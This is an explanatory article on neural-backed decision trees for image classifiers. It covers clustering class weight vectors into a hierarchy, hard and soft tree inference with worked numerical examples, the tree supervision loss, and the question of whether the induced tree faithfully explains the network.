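# Neural-backed decision trees: reading a class hierarchy off a trained image classifier, and how faithful it is

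## What is a neural-backed decision tree, and what was it meant to explain?

A neural-backed decision tree (NBDT) is an image classifier made of a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and a tree that turns those numbers into an answer such as "dog". Most image classifiers go from the numbers to the answer in a single step, but an NBDT chooses first between broad groups of classes and then between narrower ones, and it outputs each choice with its probability. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues proposed the design in *NBDT* (2020), which was published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. They claimed that the design kept the network's accuracy while letting people follow the model's decisions, two goals that researchers had often treated as conflicting.

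### How a network classifies an image

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. A neural network passes them through a series of layers, each of which combines its inputs using weights that training has set. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, describe the usual image classifier as two pieces joined together. All the layers but the last form the backbone, which turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $h(x)$, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. The last layer is linear and holds one row of weights for each class, the class weight vector $w_c$. It multiplies the feature vector by that row entry by entry, sums the products and adds a constant:

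$$z_c = \langle w_c, h(x)\rangle + b_c$$

The result $z_c$ is the logit, or score, of class $c$. Constants and vector lengths aside, it is high when the feature vector and the class weight vector point in similar directions, so $w_c$ works roughly as a template for its class. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

A function called softmax converts logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for truck become about 88%, 12% and under 1%. A class with a higher logit always gets a higher probability.

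Training adjusts the weights so that the network gives the correct class a higher probability on labelled examples. In ordinary training, each label is just one class from a list and doesn't include the fact that dogs and cats are both animals. If the trained network treats them as related, it learned that from the pictures.

Wan and colleagues used four standard image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. The usual version of ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and TinyImageNet is a cut-down version with 200. The networks came from three families that were standard in 2020. ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable. WideResNet is a ResNet with much wider layers,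 and EfficientNet scales depth, width and image resolution together. The numbers in a name indicate size, so ResNet18 has 18 layers and WideResNet28x10 has 28 layers at ten times the basic width.

### What a decision tree adds

A decision tree classifies an item through a sequence of tests. The item starts at the root, and the outcome of each test determines which branch it follows, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020), an explainer for a wider audience by Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, uses a menu as an example. The tests include whether the dish has a bun and whether it has sausage, and the leaves are dishes such as "Super Burger" and "waffle fries". Anyone who doubts the answer can check each test.

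In the simplest trees, each test checks whether a single feature $j$ is above a threshold, which Li, Song and colleagues (2022) write as $x_j > b$. An oblique tree instead tests a weighted sum of many features, $w^\top x > b$. If two features are plotted on a plane, the simple tree can cut only along horizontal and vertical lines, so it has to approximate a diagonal border with a staircase, while the oblique tree can make one slanted cut. *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, which introduced the program OC1, reports that oblique trees are often much smaller than single-feature trees, and more accurate where the problem calls for a slanted split.

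An NBDT is an oblique tree over the backbone's feature vector, so each node splits on a weighted sum of several hundred features. That rule is harder to read than one like "has a bun", and a reader learns little from it. Any explanation has to come from the groups of classes on either side of a split and the names people give those groups.

### Where saliency maps stop

When Wan and colleagues wrote, the most common explanations for image classifiers were saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a prediction. Some methods compute these maps from the network's internal weights. Others cover or alter parts of the image and measure how much the prediction changes. Fong (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, describes the purpose of saliency maps as summarising where a network "looks" for evidence.

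Saliency maps show which parts of an image affect a network's prediction, but not how the network gets from those parts to a label. The explainer by Wan and colleagues shows two photographs of grebes, a kind of water bird. Their saliency maps look almost the same and both cover the bird, yet the network labels one an eared grebe and the other a horned grebe. One of the labels is wrong, and the maps don't explain why. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a more extreme example, in which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" in a picture of a dog is essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

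Wan and colleagues wanted to know at what level a model went wrong, such as whether it confused animals with vehicles or only one breed of dog with another. A decision tree can show this in principle, but trees had done badly on images, trailing neural networks by as much as 40 percentage points on TinyImageNet, according to the explainer. Ordinary trees mostly test individual pixels, and a single pixel carries almost no information about what a picture contains.

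They also needed a definition of interpretability to judge whether they had succeeded. There was no agreed one, so they took theirs from earlier work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Under that definition, a model is interpretable if a person can check its prediction and notice when it has made a sizable mistake. This standard is sensible, and a survey can measure it. But it concerns what people can do with an explanation, so an explanation could meet it and still misdescribe the model's computation.

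### Earlier trees drawn from networks

The idea of extracting a tree from a network was about 25 years old by then. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik presented a program called TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN treats the network as a black box. It labels examples with the network's answers instead of the true ones and grows a tree to reproduce those answers. Fewer real examples reach the lower parts of the tree, so TREPAN generates new ones that satisfy all the tests leading to that point in the tree and has the network label those too. It considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing a split.

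Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity, the share of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same answer. On a heart-disease data set of 303 examples with 13 features, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the TREPAN tree 81.8%. A standard tree learner working from the data alone was right 71.0% of the time. Fidelity was 94.1% on this data set and 85.7% on a set of DNA sequences. These were small problems, and the networks had at most one hidden layer.

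Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, tried the same on images of handwritten digits. Each inner node of their tree applies a learned filter to the pixels and gives a probability of taking the right branch instead of the left, and each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits. The tree reached at most 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels. It reached 96.76% when trained on a blend of the true labels and a network's predictions, well short of the network's 99.21%. Frosst and Hinton wrote that the tree mimics the network's input-output function "but works in a completely different way". They proposed using it in place of the network and did not claim that it showed how the network worked.

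The standard objection to fitting a tree to a trained network is that a tree that imitates the network's outputs cannot show how the network arrives at them, because many different models can reach similar accuracy on the same data, as Li and colleagues point out. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes post-hoc methods, which use a separate explainer to interpret a finished model, from self-interpretable networks, which produce an explanation as part of making the prediction.

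Researchers had built hybrids of neural networks and decision trees for larger image collections before 2020. Wan and colleagues objected that these lost accuracy or the properties that make a tree readable. Some averaged the votes of many trees, so no single path led to the answer. Others had leaves that stood for a mixture of classes, or had only two levels with a very large number of options at each. Wan and colleagues wanted an NBDT to have one tree, one path to each answer and one class at each leaf, with accuracy close to that of the network it came from.

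### The method in outline

The NBDT keeps the backbone and changes only how the last layer's weights produce an answer. Wan and colleagues divide the procedure into four steps, two for building the model and two for using it.

1. Take a trained network and build a tree of classes by clustering its class weight vectors, so that classes with similar vectors sit close together. This tree is the induced hierarchy. Its leaves are the single classes, and each inner node is a group of classes that the tree splits further.
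2. Train the network again, or fine-tune it, with an extra term called the tree supervision loss, which rewards correct class probabilities as computed through the tree.
3. To classify a new image, run it through the backbone to get the feature vector.
4. Use the last layer as a tree. At each inner node, compare the feature vector with one vector for each child, turn the scores into probabilities with softmax, and work towards a leaf.

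For a photograph of a dog, an ordinary network outputs "dog", while the NBDT in the explainer outputs "animal", "chordate" (the group of animals that includes vertebrates), "carnivore" and then "dog". For a picture of a cat, the published software prints animal at 99.47%, chordate at 99.20%, carnivore at 99.42% and cat at 99.86%.

Wan and colleagues name the inner nodes only after clustering has built the tree. They use WordNet, a database of English that arranges nouns by kind, listing dog under mammal and mammal under animal. Each inner node is named after the most specific WordNet concept that its classes share. The tree itself comes from the weights, so Li and colleagues are wrong to describe the CIFAR-10 tree as induced from WordNet. All the nodes share one backbone, which runs once per image, though a drawing in the explainer can suggest otherwise because it puts a neural network inside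 every node.

The first step has also been used on its own. *HCL-FF* (2026), a paper on an alternative way of training networks, still uses the NBDT procedure to get a class hierarchy for any dataset without people having to draw one up.

### Three things a tree can get right

Wan and colleagues wrote that decision trees "provide insight into the decision process", which could refer to either of two processes. If the NBDT itself is the classifier, its path is part of how it reached the answer, although the path leaves out everything that happened in the backbone. If someone uses the tree to explain the original network, which scores all classes side by side, the tree is a post-hoc explanation like TREPAN's and faces the same objection. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same tests as any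 other explanation, so even in the first case the tree would need testing.

It helps to distinguish three properties. The first is prediction agreement, which is how often the tree and the original network give the same answer. Craven and Shavlik called this fidelity. It differs from accuracy because two models that are each right on 95% of images can disagree on as many as 10% of them if they get different images wrong.

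A tree is faithful if it describes how the network reaches its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Nobody can observe the network's process directly, so, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, researchers rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. One test is to scramble the model's weights and check whether the explanation changes. If it stays the same, it explained nothing about the model, a principle for which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues.

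Human match is whether the tree groups and splits the classes as people would. It is related to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to understand a prediction about whether someone will reoffend.

Much of the literature that Jacovi and Goldberg survey assumes that two models give the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. If so, agreement would be enough to establish faithfulness. Rudin gives a counterexample from the courts, in which a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model could reproduce most of those predictions from race alone. Anyone who used the second model to explain the first would wrongly conclude that the first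 model used race.

The same can happen with a tree of image classes. Suppose the ten CIFAR-10 classes are arranged at random in a binary tree, with frog beside truck and ship beside cat, and each node chooses the side that contains the class with the network's highest logit. This tree gives the network's answer on every image, because the winning class is always on the chosen side. The same is true of all 34,459,425 possible binary trees over the ten classes. These trees prescribe different sequences of choices, so they cannot all describe how the network gets from ten classes to one, and perfect agreement gives no reason to prefer one tree to another. An NBDT scores a group by the average of its class weight vectors rather than by its highest-scoring class, so its agreement with the network isn't guaranteed and has to be measured.

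## How is a class hierarchy read off a network's weights?

Prediction agreement cannot single out one tree, so Wan, Dunlap and colleagues derived the tree from the trained network's class weight vectors. The documentation of their software, *Neural-Backed Decision Trees*, describes a program that loads a trained network, places these vectors at the leaves of a tree and clusters them. The procedure needs no images and has four steps.

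1. Take the class weight vector $w_c$ of every class.
2. Divide each vector by its own length, so that all of them have length one and differ only in direction.
3. Treat each class as a group of one. Merge the two closest groups, and repeat until a single group remains.
4. Give each inner node the average of the vectors of all the leaves below it.

Each merge creates one inner node, so ten classes give nine inner nodes and ImageNet's 1,000 classes give 999. The last merge creates the root, where classification starts.

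### Why a row of weights can stand for a class

Among feature vectors of a given length, the one that points along $w_c$ gets the highest score for class $c$. *HCL-FF* therefore treats each row as a prototype, a direction in feature space that represents the row's class.

Subtracting one logit from another shows what it means for two prototypes to be close:

$$z_a - z_b = \langle w_a - w_b,\, h(x)\rangle + (b_a - b_b)$$

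If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are nearly equal, the first term on the right is small for any image whose feature vector has an ordinary length. The network then gives the two classes almost the same score, apart from a constant. The network is therefore liable to confuse classes with similar vectors, and the clustering groups these classes early.

### Which groups count as closest?

Once classes are merged into groups, the clustering needs a rule, called a linkage, for measuring the distance between groups. Wan and colleagues specify hierarchical agglomerative clustering, which merges from the bottom up, but neither they nor the software's documentation specifies a linkage. *HCL-FF*, which follows the NBDT procedure, uses Ward linkage.

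Ward linkage measures how spread out a group is by adding up the squared distances from its members to their average. At each step it makes the merge that increases the total spread least, as *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) explains. For groups $A$ and $B$ with averages $m_A$ and $m_B$, *Estimating Staged Event Tree Models via Hierarchical Clustering on the Simplex* (2026) gives the cost of a merge as

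$$D(A,B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert m_A - m_B\rVert^2$$

where $|A|$ is the number of members of $A$. The fraction is 1/2 for two single classes and 5/2 for two groups of five, so at the same distance the larger merge costs five times as much. This is why Ward linkage tends to produce compact groups of similar size.

The formula assumes straight-line distance. The squared distance between two vectors of length one at an angle $\theta$ is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so after step 2 the method compares the vectors' directions rather than their positions.

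The method never undoes a merge, and *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study* (2025) warns that taking the best step each time may not lead to the best grouping. Suppose four classes have unit vectors at 0, 20, 39 and 60 degrees. Ward linkage merges the closest pair, 20 and 39, then adds 0, so the root separates these three classes from the one at 60. The total spread within those two groups is 0.225. Pairing 0 with 20 and 39 with 60 would have given a spread of only 0.127, but the first merge ruled that out.

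### Four classes in a plane

Real class weight vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the procedure. Suppose the vectors for cat, dog, car and truck all have length one and point at 10, 30, 100 and 140 degrees. Their coordinates are (0.985, 0.174), (0.866, 0.500), (−0.174, 0.985) and (−0.766, 0.643). The four classes form six pairs to compare.

| Pair | Angle between them | Distance | Cost of merging |
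|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 20° | 0.347 | 0.060 |
| car, truck | 40° | 0.684 | 0.234 |
| dog, car | 70° | 1.147 | 0.658 |
| cat, car | 90° | 1.414 | 1.000 |
| dog, truck | 110° | 1.638 | 1.342 |
| cat, truck | 130° | 1.813 | 1.643 |

Cat and dog merge first. Their average is (0.925, 0.337), which points at 20 degrees and has length 0.985. Adding car to this pair would increase the total squared distance from the classes to their cluster averages by 1.085, and adding truck would increase it by 1.970. Merging car with truck would still increase it by only 0.234, so they merge next. Their average is (−0.470, 0.814), at 120 degrees, with length 0.940. The last merge joins the two pairs and increases the total by 2.174. The root's vector is the average of all four classes, (0.228, 0.575).

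The averages have lengths below one because the vectors being averaged point in different directions. The more their directions differ, the shorter the average. The root's vector has length 0.619, but it isn't used in classification because the root has no sibling to be compared with.

### Scaled or raw vectors?

Wan and colleagues are inconsistent about which vectors go into these averages. Their figure shows leaf vectors scaled to length one, but their formulas for running the tree use the rows as the network stores them. The two methods can give averages that point in different directions when the rows have different lengths. If dog's raw vector were three times as long as cat's, the average of the raw vectors would point at 25 degrees instead of 20, closer to dog.

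An appendix on the implementation settles which vectors the software uses to classify images. The inner product of a feature vector with an average of weight vectors equals the average of the separate inner products:

$$\Big\langle h(x),\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} w_c\Big\rangle = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\langle w_c, h(x)\rangle$$

Wan and colleagues use this identity to avoid computing the inner-node vectors. Their program instead averages the network's ordinary logits over the $n$ classes in a group. These logits come from raw weights, so the running tree in effect uses raw vectors. The logits also include the constants $b_c$, which the identity leaves out.

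The published method thus uses scaled vectors to build the tree and raw ones to send images down it. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of methods for finding concepts inside networks, notes that the NBDT also changes its measure of closeness, clustering by distance but choosing branches by inner product. The construction does not guarantee that a group that is compact by distance will also score highest by inner product.

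Scaling before clustering keeps the length of a class's vector from affecting the hierarchy. If dog's vector were three times as long and left unscaled, Ward linkage would merge car and truck first and then add cat to them, because adding cat there has a lower linkage value (1.684) than joining cat to dog (2.181). Dog would end up alone on one side of the root, even though its direction had not changed.

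But scaling also means that two networks with identical outputs on every image can yield different trees. Adding the same vector to every row changes all the logits of an image by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged because they depend only on differences between logits. It does, however, change the directions of the rows. In the four-class example, adding (0.47, −0.81) to each vector moves cat to about −24 degrees, dog to −13, car to 31 and truck to 209. After scaling, car is now grouped with cat and dog, and truck is on its own.

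Ordinary training limits this freedom. The classification loss doesn't change the average of the rows, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Wan and colleagues used, shrinks it towards zero. This makes the tree less arbitrary, but its shape then depends partly on the penalty and not only on how the network tells images apart.

### What the procedure forces on the tree

Each merge joins exactly two groups, so every split has two branches. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), which applies Ward linkage to vectors from inside image networks, also produces a full binary tree. If three classes are equally related, such as three breeds of terrier, the procedure still has to pair two of them and leave the third out, and nothing in the tree marks that pairing as arbitrary.

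Each class also appears in only one place in the tree. Wan and colleagues point out that a bird is an animal, like a cat, but looks more like an airplane because both appear against the sky. A network could use both similarities, but the tree can show only one of them where bird first joins another group. Kang and Lin (2021), in *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers*, build trees from how often a classifier mistakes one class for another. Their method allows more than two branches at a node and can list a class twice, so cat can be grouped with dog in one place and with tiger in another.

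Clustering returns a tree even when the classes have no tree structure at all. Suppose all the class weight vectors are equally far apart, at distance $d$. The averages of two groups of sizes $a$ and $b$ are then separated by a squared distance of

$$\frac{d^2}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}\Big)$$

and multiplying by Ward's factor $ab/(a+b)$ leaves $d^2/2$, whatever the sizes. Every possible merge costs the same at every stage. Ward linkage then has no preference among the possible trees, and the program returns whichever one its handling of ties happens to produce. In the corresponding case, where a classifier confuses every pair of classes equally often, Kang and Lin's method places all the classes directly under the root.

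Near-ties would be hard to notice in the finished tree, because the induced hierarchy keeps only the groups and not the merging costs that would reveal them. In the four-class example, the costs range from 0.060 to 2.174, which clearly indicates two separate pairs. A tree built on near-ties would have the same kind of branches and look just as definite.

### Where the names come from

The name of an inner node is the most specific WordNet concept that covers all its classes. The node above cat and dog is named "carnivore", and the node above car and truck is named "motor vehicle". The root of the four-class tree is named "whole", a concept that includes both living things and manufactured objects.

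The naming rule uses no images, and all it takes from the network is the list of classes in the group. Two networks that group the classes in the same way therefore get the same names, even if one separates animals from vehicles by shape and the other by background. *SegNBDT* (2020), a follow-up that extends the method to labelling every pixel of an image, describes this as a major limitation and calls rules such as "Animal vs. Vehicle" only hypothesized. Wan and colleagues also treat the names as hypotheses and test them on images of classes the network has not seen.

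The node names can mislead. The released software printed animal, chordate, carnivore and cat for the picture of a cat. For a zebra, which is not among the ten CIFAR-10 classes, it printed animal, ungulate (a hoofed mammal) and horse. The "animal" node must therefore split into "chordate" and "ungulate", although ungulates are chordates. The "chordate" branch holds bird, cat, dog and frog, and the "ungulate" branch holds deer and horse. The 99.20% beside "chordate" is the probability of the first group against the second, not the probability that the picture shows a chordate.

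This happens because the rule names each group by what its own members share, without checking whether the sibling group shares it too. The rule can also select the same name for two groups. All six CIFAR-10 animals are vertebrates, so "vertebrate" is the most specific concept for both the group of six and the group of four. The software prints "animal" and "chordate" instead, probably because it uses a broader concept when another node already has the specific one.

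On ImageNet, the rule can usefully name only some of the 999 inner nodes. A group whose classes come from distant parts of WordNet may share nothing more specific than "whole". WordNet also sorts things by kind, so it has no suitable name for a group whose members share a shape or a setting. In a CIFAR-100 tree, Wan and colleagues found some groups that matched WordNet concepts such as "vehicle" and others that they described as "cylindrical" or "blue background". If a class is missing from WordNet, the software gives it a made-up identifier. Training still works, but the analysis tools cannot supply WordNet names.

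### A tree used without its names

*HCL-FF* shows that the groups can be useful even if nobody interprets them. It modifies the Forward-Forward algorithm, which trains each layer of a network on its own objective instead of passing error signals back from the output. In earlier versions, even the first layers had to tell all the classes apart, which is hard for layers that detect only simple features. *HCL-FF* trains the early layers to distinguish broad groups and the later layers to distinguish progressively finer ones.

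The method derives its groups of classes from a network first trained without any hierarchy. It freezes that network, fits a linear classifier to its final features, scales each row of the classifier's weight matrix to length one, and clusters the rows with Ward linkage. It then trains a new network from scratch, assigning levels of the tree to its 17 layers. Each layer scores a group by averaging the scores of its classes, much as the NBDT software does.

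Adding the hierarchy to an otherwise complete version of the method raised accuracy from 63.77% to 70.76% on CIFAR-100, but only from 91.05% to 91.83% on CIFAR-10, which has far fewer classes to group. The source of the tree mattered less. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 71.01% with a tree taken from WordNet, 70.76% with the tree from the weights, and 69.59% with a tree built by clustering numerical representations of the class names. The comparison did not include a random tree, so it does not show how much of the gain came from grouping similar classes and how much from giving the early layers fewer groups to tell apart.

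## How does the tree classify an image, and why is the network retrained for it?

Clustering sets the shape of the tree, and Wan and colleagues reuse the network's last layer to decide how an image moves through it. They start from the simplest tree, a root with one leaf for every class. This tree compares the image's feature vector with the vector at each leaf and picks the class with the highest score. The last layer does the same, so the tree always gives the network's answer. Any disagreement between an NBDT and its network must therefore come from the inner nodes. The released software can build the one-level tree, which Wan and colleagues use as a sanity check when debugging.

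### From logits to branch probabilities

Because averaging weight vectors amounts to averaging logits, the score of an inner node $j$ is simply the mean logit of the classes below it:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|L(j)|}\sum_{c \in L(j)} z_c$$

Here $L(j)$ is the set of leaves below node $j$, and a leaf's score is just its own logit. At each inner node $i$, a softmax over the children $C(i)$ turns their scores into branch probabilities:

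$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{m \in C(i)} e^{s_m}}$$

When a node has two children, their probabilities depend only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 gives each child 50%, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring child 73%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%.

Running the whole tree on a CIFAR-10 image requires only the network's ten logits, not the image or the backbone. The software wraps the finished network and computes all nine branch decisions from its output. The tree has no separate detector for animals or vehicles.

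### Hard and soft inference

Hard inference is the classic way to use a decision tree. The image starts at the root and moves at each node to the child with the highest probability,

$$\text{next node} = \arg\max_{j \in C(i)} p(j \mid i),$$

until it reaches a leaf. There is no way back, so one wrong turn near the root makes the right answer unreachable. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) calls this the cheapest way to run a tree and the easier one to interpret, at some cost in accuracy. The saving in computation means little for an NBDT, because the backbone does nearly all the work before the tree comes into play.

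Soft inference follows every path. Wan and colleagues multiply the branch probabilities from the root to each leaf and choose the leaf with the highest product:

$$p(k) = \prod_{i \in P_k} p\big(C_k(i) \mid i\big), \qquad \hat{k} = \arg\max_k p(k)$$

$P_k$ is the set of inner nodes on the path to class $k$, and $C_k(i)$ is the child of node $i$ on that path. The products for all the leaves add to 1, as the network's probabilities do. A confident choice low in the tree can now make up for an uncertain one higher up.

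Soft inference makes a decision longer to explain. With hard inference, a reader can check the whole decision by checking each choice on one path. Soft inference compares the probabilities of all leaves, so the explanation must also include probabilities on branches outside the reported path. On ImageNet that means 999 inner nodes, compared with about ten on a single path if the tree is balanced.

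### Two pictures of a cat

Take the four-class tree from the clustering example, whose root separates cat and dog from car and truck. Suppose the network gives a picture of a cat the logits 5 for cat, 1 for dog, 3.3 for car and 3.1 for truck. The network's answer is cat, by a wide margin. The tree begins with the group averages:

$$s_{\text{animals}} = \frac{5 + 1}{2} = 3.0, \qquad s_{\text{vehicles}} = \frac{3.3 + 3.1}{2} = 3.2$$

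The vehicles score 0.2 higher than the animals, so their probability at the root is 55.0%, against 45.0% for the animals. Hard inference follows the vehicle branch and returns car, because 3.3 is higher than 3.1. It never compares cat with car, although cat has the highest logit.

Soft inference goes on to the lower splits. Cat leads dog by 4 and gets 98.2% of the animal branch. Car leads truck by only 0.2 and gets 55.0% of the vehicle branch. The products are

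$$p(\text{cat}) = 0.450 \times 0.982 = 0.442, \qquad p(\text{car}) = 0.550 \times 0.550 = 0.302$$

and soft inference returns cat.

Now raise the vehicles a little, so that the logits are 5, 1, 4.2 and 3.8. Cat still has the highest logit, and the network still answers cat. The animals' average is again 3.0, but the vehicles' is now 4.0, and a lead of 1 gives them 73.1% at the root. Car gets 59.9% of the vehicle branch, so

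$$p(\text{cat}) = 0.269 \times 0.982 = 0.264, \qquad p(\text{car}) = 0.731 \times 0.599 = 0.438$$

and both kinds of inference return car.

| | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logits** | 5 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Network's probabilities | 74.0% | 1.4% | 13.5% | 11.1% |
| Soft tree's probabilities | 44.2% | 0.8% | 30.2% | 24.8% |
| **Logits** | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Network's probabilities | 56.5% | 1.0% | 25.4% | 17.0% |
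| Soft tree's probabilities | 26.4% | 0.5% | 43.8% | 29.3% |

In both cases, the error comes from dog's low logit, which lowers the average of the only group that contains cat. A higher dog logit would have corrected the answer, even though dog is the wrong class. With the vehicles at 3.3 and 3.1, a dog logit above 1.4 would have put the animals ahead at the root, and hard inference would have returned cat. With the vehicles at 4.2 and 3.8, the dog logit would have needed to be above 3 for hard inference to return cat, and above about 2.1 for soft inference.

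Soft inference cannot correct a mistake at the root if the root gives the vehicles more than two thirds of the probability. Car and truck are the only two vehicle classes, so one of them gets at least half of that, which is more than one third. The animals share less than one third, so cat cannot have the highest probability. The vehicles get 55.0% in the first example, which is below the two-thirds limit, and 73.1% in the second, which is above it.

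Even below the limit, the outcome depends on how evenly the other group's probability is split between its classes. If cat stays at 5 and dog at 1, but car scores 4.2 and truck 2.2, the vehicles' average is still 3.2, as in the first example. But car now takes 88.1% of its branch and ends with 48.4%, ahead of cat's 44.2%. So cat won the first example partly because the network scored car and truck almost equally, which a printed path of "animal, 45%; cat, 98%" doesn't show.

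### Could the tree avoid these errors without retraining?

A different group score would remove the disagreement altogether. Suppose each node used

$$s_j = \log \sum_{c \in L(j)} e^{z_c}$$

in place of the average. The terms $e^{s_m}$ of a node's children would then add up to the node's own $e^{s_i}$, and each branch probability would be $e^{s_j}/e^{s_i}$. Along a path everything cancels except the leaf's term and the root's:

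$$p(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}}$$

This is the network's ordinary softmax. In the first example, the animals would get 75.4% at the root instead of 45.0%, because $e^5$ outweighs everything else.

But the cancellation works for any tree, so, as with picking the side that holds the highest logit, perfect agreement would not be evidence for the induced hierarchy over a random one. The score would also no longer be an inner product with a single vector, so the splits would no longer be flat cuts through feature space. Averaging keeps one vector for each node and makes the result depend on the grouping, because a group scores well only if its members tend to score well together, which ordinary training does not require.

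### What the tree costs an ordinary network

Wan and colleagues measured the cost by running the tree on a ResNet18 that had had no training for it. These are accuracies on test images:

| Dataset | Classes | Network | Soft inference | Hard inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.97% | 94.38% | 94.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.92% | 61.93% | 57.63% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 64.13% | 45.51% | 39.57% |

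On CIFAR-10, the tree is about half a percentage point less accurate than the network. The gap grows to 14 points with soft inference and 18 with hard inference on CIFAR-100, and to 19 and 25 on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the network classifies 75.92% of the images correctly and the soft tree 61.93%, so their predictions must differ on at least 13.99% of the images. An induced hierarchy used without retraining the network is therefore a poor substitute for the network when there are many classes.

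Group size is a likely reason, though Wan and colleagues did not test it. In a group of $n$ classes, one extra point on a single logit raises the average by $1/n$, so the split at the top of a large tree depends mostly on classes that are not in the image. If the root of a 100-class tree splits the classes into two halves of 50, the correct class's logit has a weight of 1/50 in its side's score. A lead of 10 points over every other class would make the network practically certain, but it would put the correct side only 0.2 ahead at the root, which gives that side a probability of 55%. Raising the other 49 logits on that side by one point each would add 0.98, nearly five times as much.

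Clustering helps here to the extent that the logits of classes with similar vectors rise and fall together. For example, an image of a cat that raises the logits for dog, fox and tiger also raises the score of the group containing them. On 100 classes, this evidently happened often enough to keep the tree's accuracy far above chance, but not often enough to match the network's.

### The tree supervision loss

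Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on an example. Classifiers normally use cross-entropy, which for an image of class $y$ is $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. This loss is 0 when $p(y)$ is 1 and grows without limit as $p(y)$ approaches 0.

Wan and colleagues point out that this loss separates the vectors of single classes but does nothing to separate those of inner nodes. They add a second cross-entropy, computed from the soft tree's probabilities:

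$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_t\,\big(-\log p_{\text{net}}(y)\big) + \omega_t\,\big(-\log p_{\text{tree}}(y)\big)$$

The second term is the tree supervision loss. The weights $\beta_t$ and $\omega_t$ set how much each term counts, and they change with the epoch $t$ (one full pass through the training images).

Since $p_{\text{tree}}(y)$ is a product, its logarithm is a sum:

$$-\log p_{\text{tree}}(y) = \sum_{i \in P_y} -\log p\big(C_y(i) \mid i\big)$$

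Only nodes on the correct path contribute to the loss, and each has its own term. A picture of a horse should go to "animal" at the root and then towards "horse" at each later node, and the loss at each of these nodes is larger when the tree gives the correct branch less probability. For the cat with logits 5, 1, 4.2 and 3.8, nearly all the loss comes from the root, where the tree chose the wrong branch. The root contributes 1.313, and the split between cat and dog contributes only 0.018.

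Calculus gives the direction in which each loss pushes the four logits. A positive number means that training tries to raise the logit.

| | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | +0.435 | −0.010 | −0.254 | −0.170 |
| Tree supervision loss | +0.384 | +0.348 | −0.366 | −0.366 |

The two losses differ most in their effect on dog's logit. The ordinary loss lowers every wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's probability, so raising dog's logit on a picture of a cat never reduces the loss. The tree supervision loss raises dog's logit almost as strongly as cat's, because both count equally towards the animals' average. If dog's logit rose from 1 to 3.2 and nothing else changed, the animals would average 4.1 against the vehicles' 4.0, and both kinds of inference would return cat.

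The loss therefore changes the network itself, training it to give similar scores to classes that the hierarchy groups together. Similar scores don't establish whether the network uses those groups to classify an image.

### How the second training runs

After getting the hierarchy from an ordinary trained network, Wan and colleagues trained again, from scratch where they could. They trained ResNet18 on the smaller datasets for 200 epochs. The learning rate (the size of each adjustment) started at 0.1 and fell by 90% three sevenths of the way through training and again at five sevenths. They could not reproduce WideResNet's published accuracy, so they fine-tuned an already trained one with a starting rate of 0.01.

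The final network is trained from scratch, so it takes only the arrangement of classes from the network that supplied the tree. The vectors at the nodes are averages of the new network's weights. Clustering those weights might give a somewhat different tree, and the procedure doesn't check for this.

Wan and colleagues found that the tree supervision loss slows learning in the early epochs, when the class weight vectors are still nearly meaningless and their averages even more so. They therefore increase $\omega_t$ linearly from 0 to 0.5 on the two CIFAR datasets, and from 0 to 5 on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. Meanwhile $\beta_t$ decreases linearly, staying between 0 and 1. The network thus first learns to tell the classes apart, then increasingly learns to do so through the tree. The appendix instead gives constant weights of 1 and 10, the settings from the paper's first version.

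### Why early splits count for more

Wan and colleagues write that their loss gives extra weight to decisions near the root, which encourages the network to get broad categories right. They link this to the NBDT being better at sorting unseen kinds of object into groups such as animal and vehicle.

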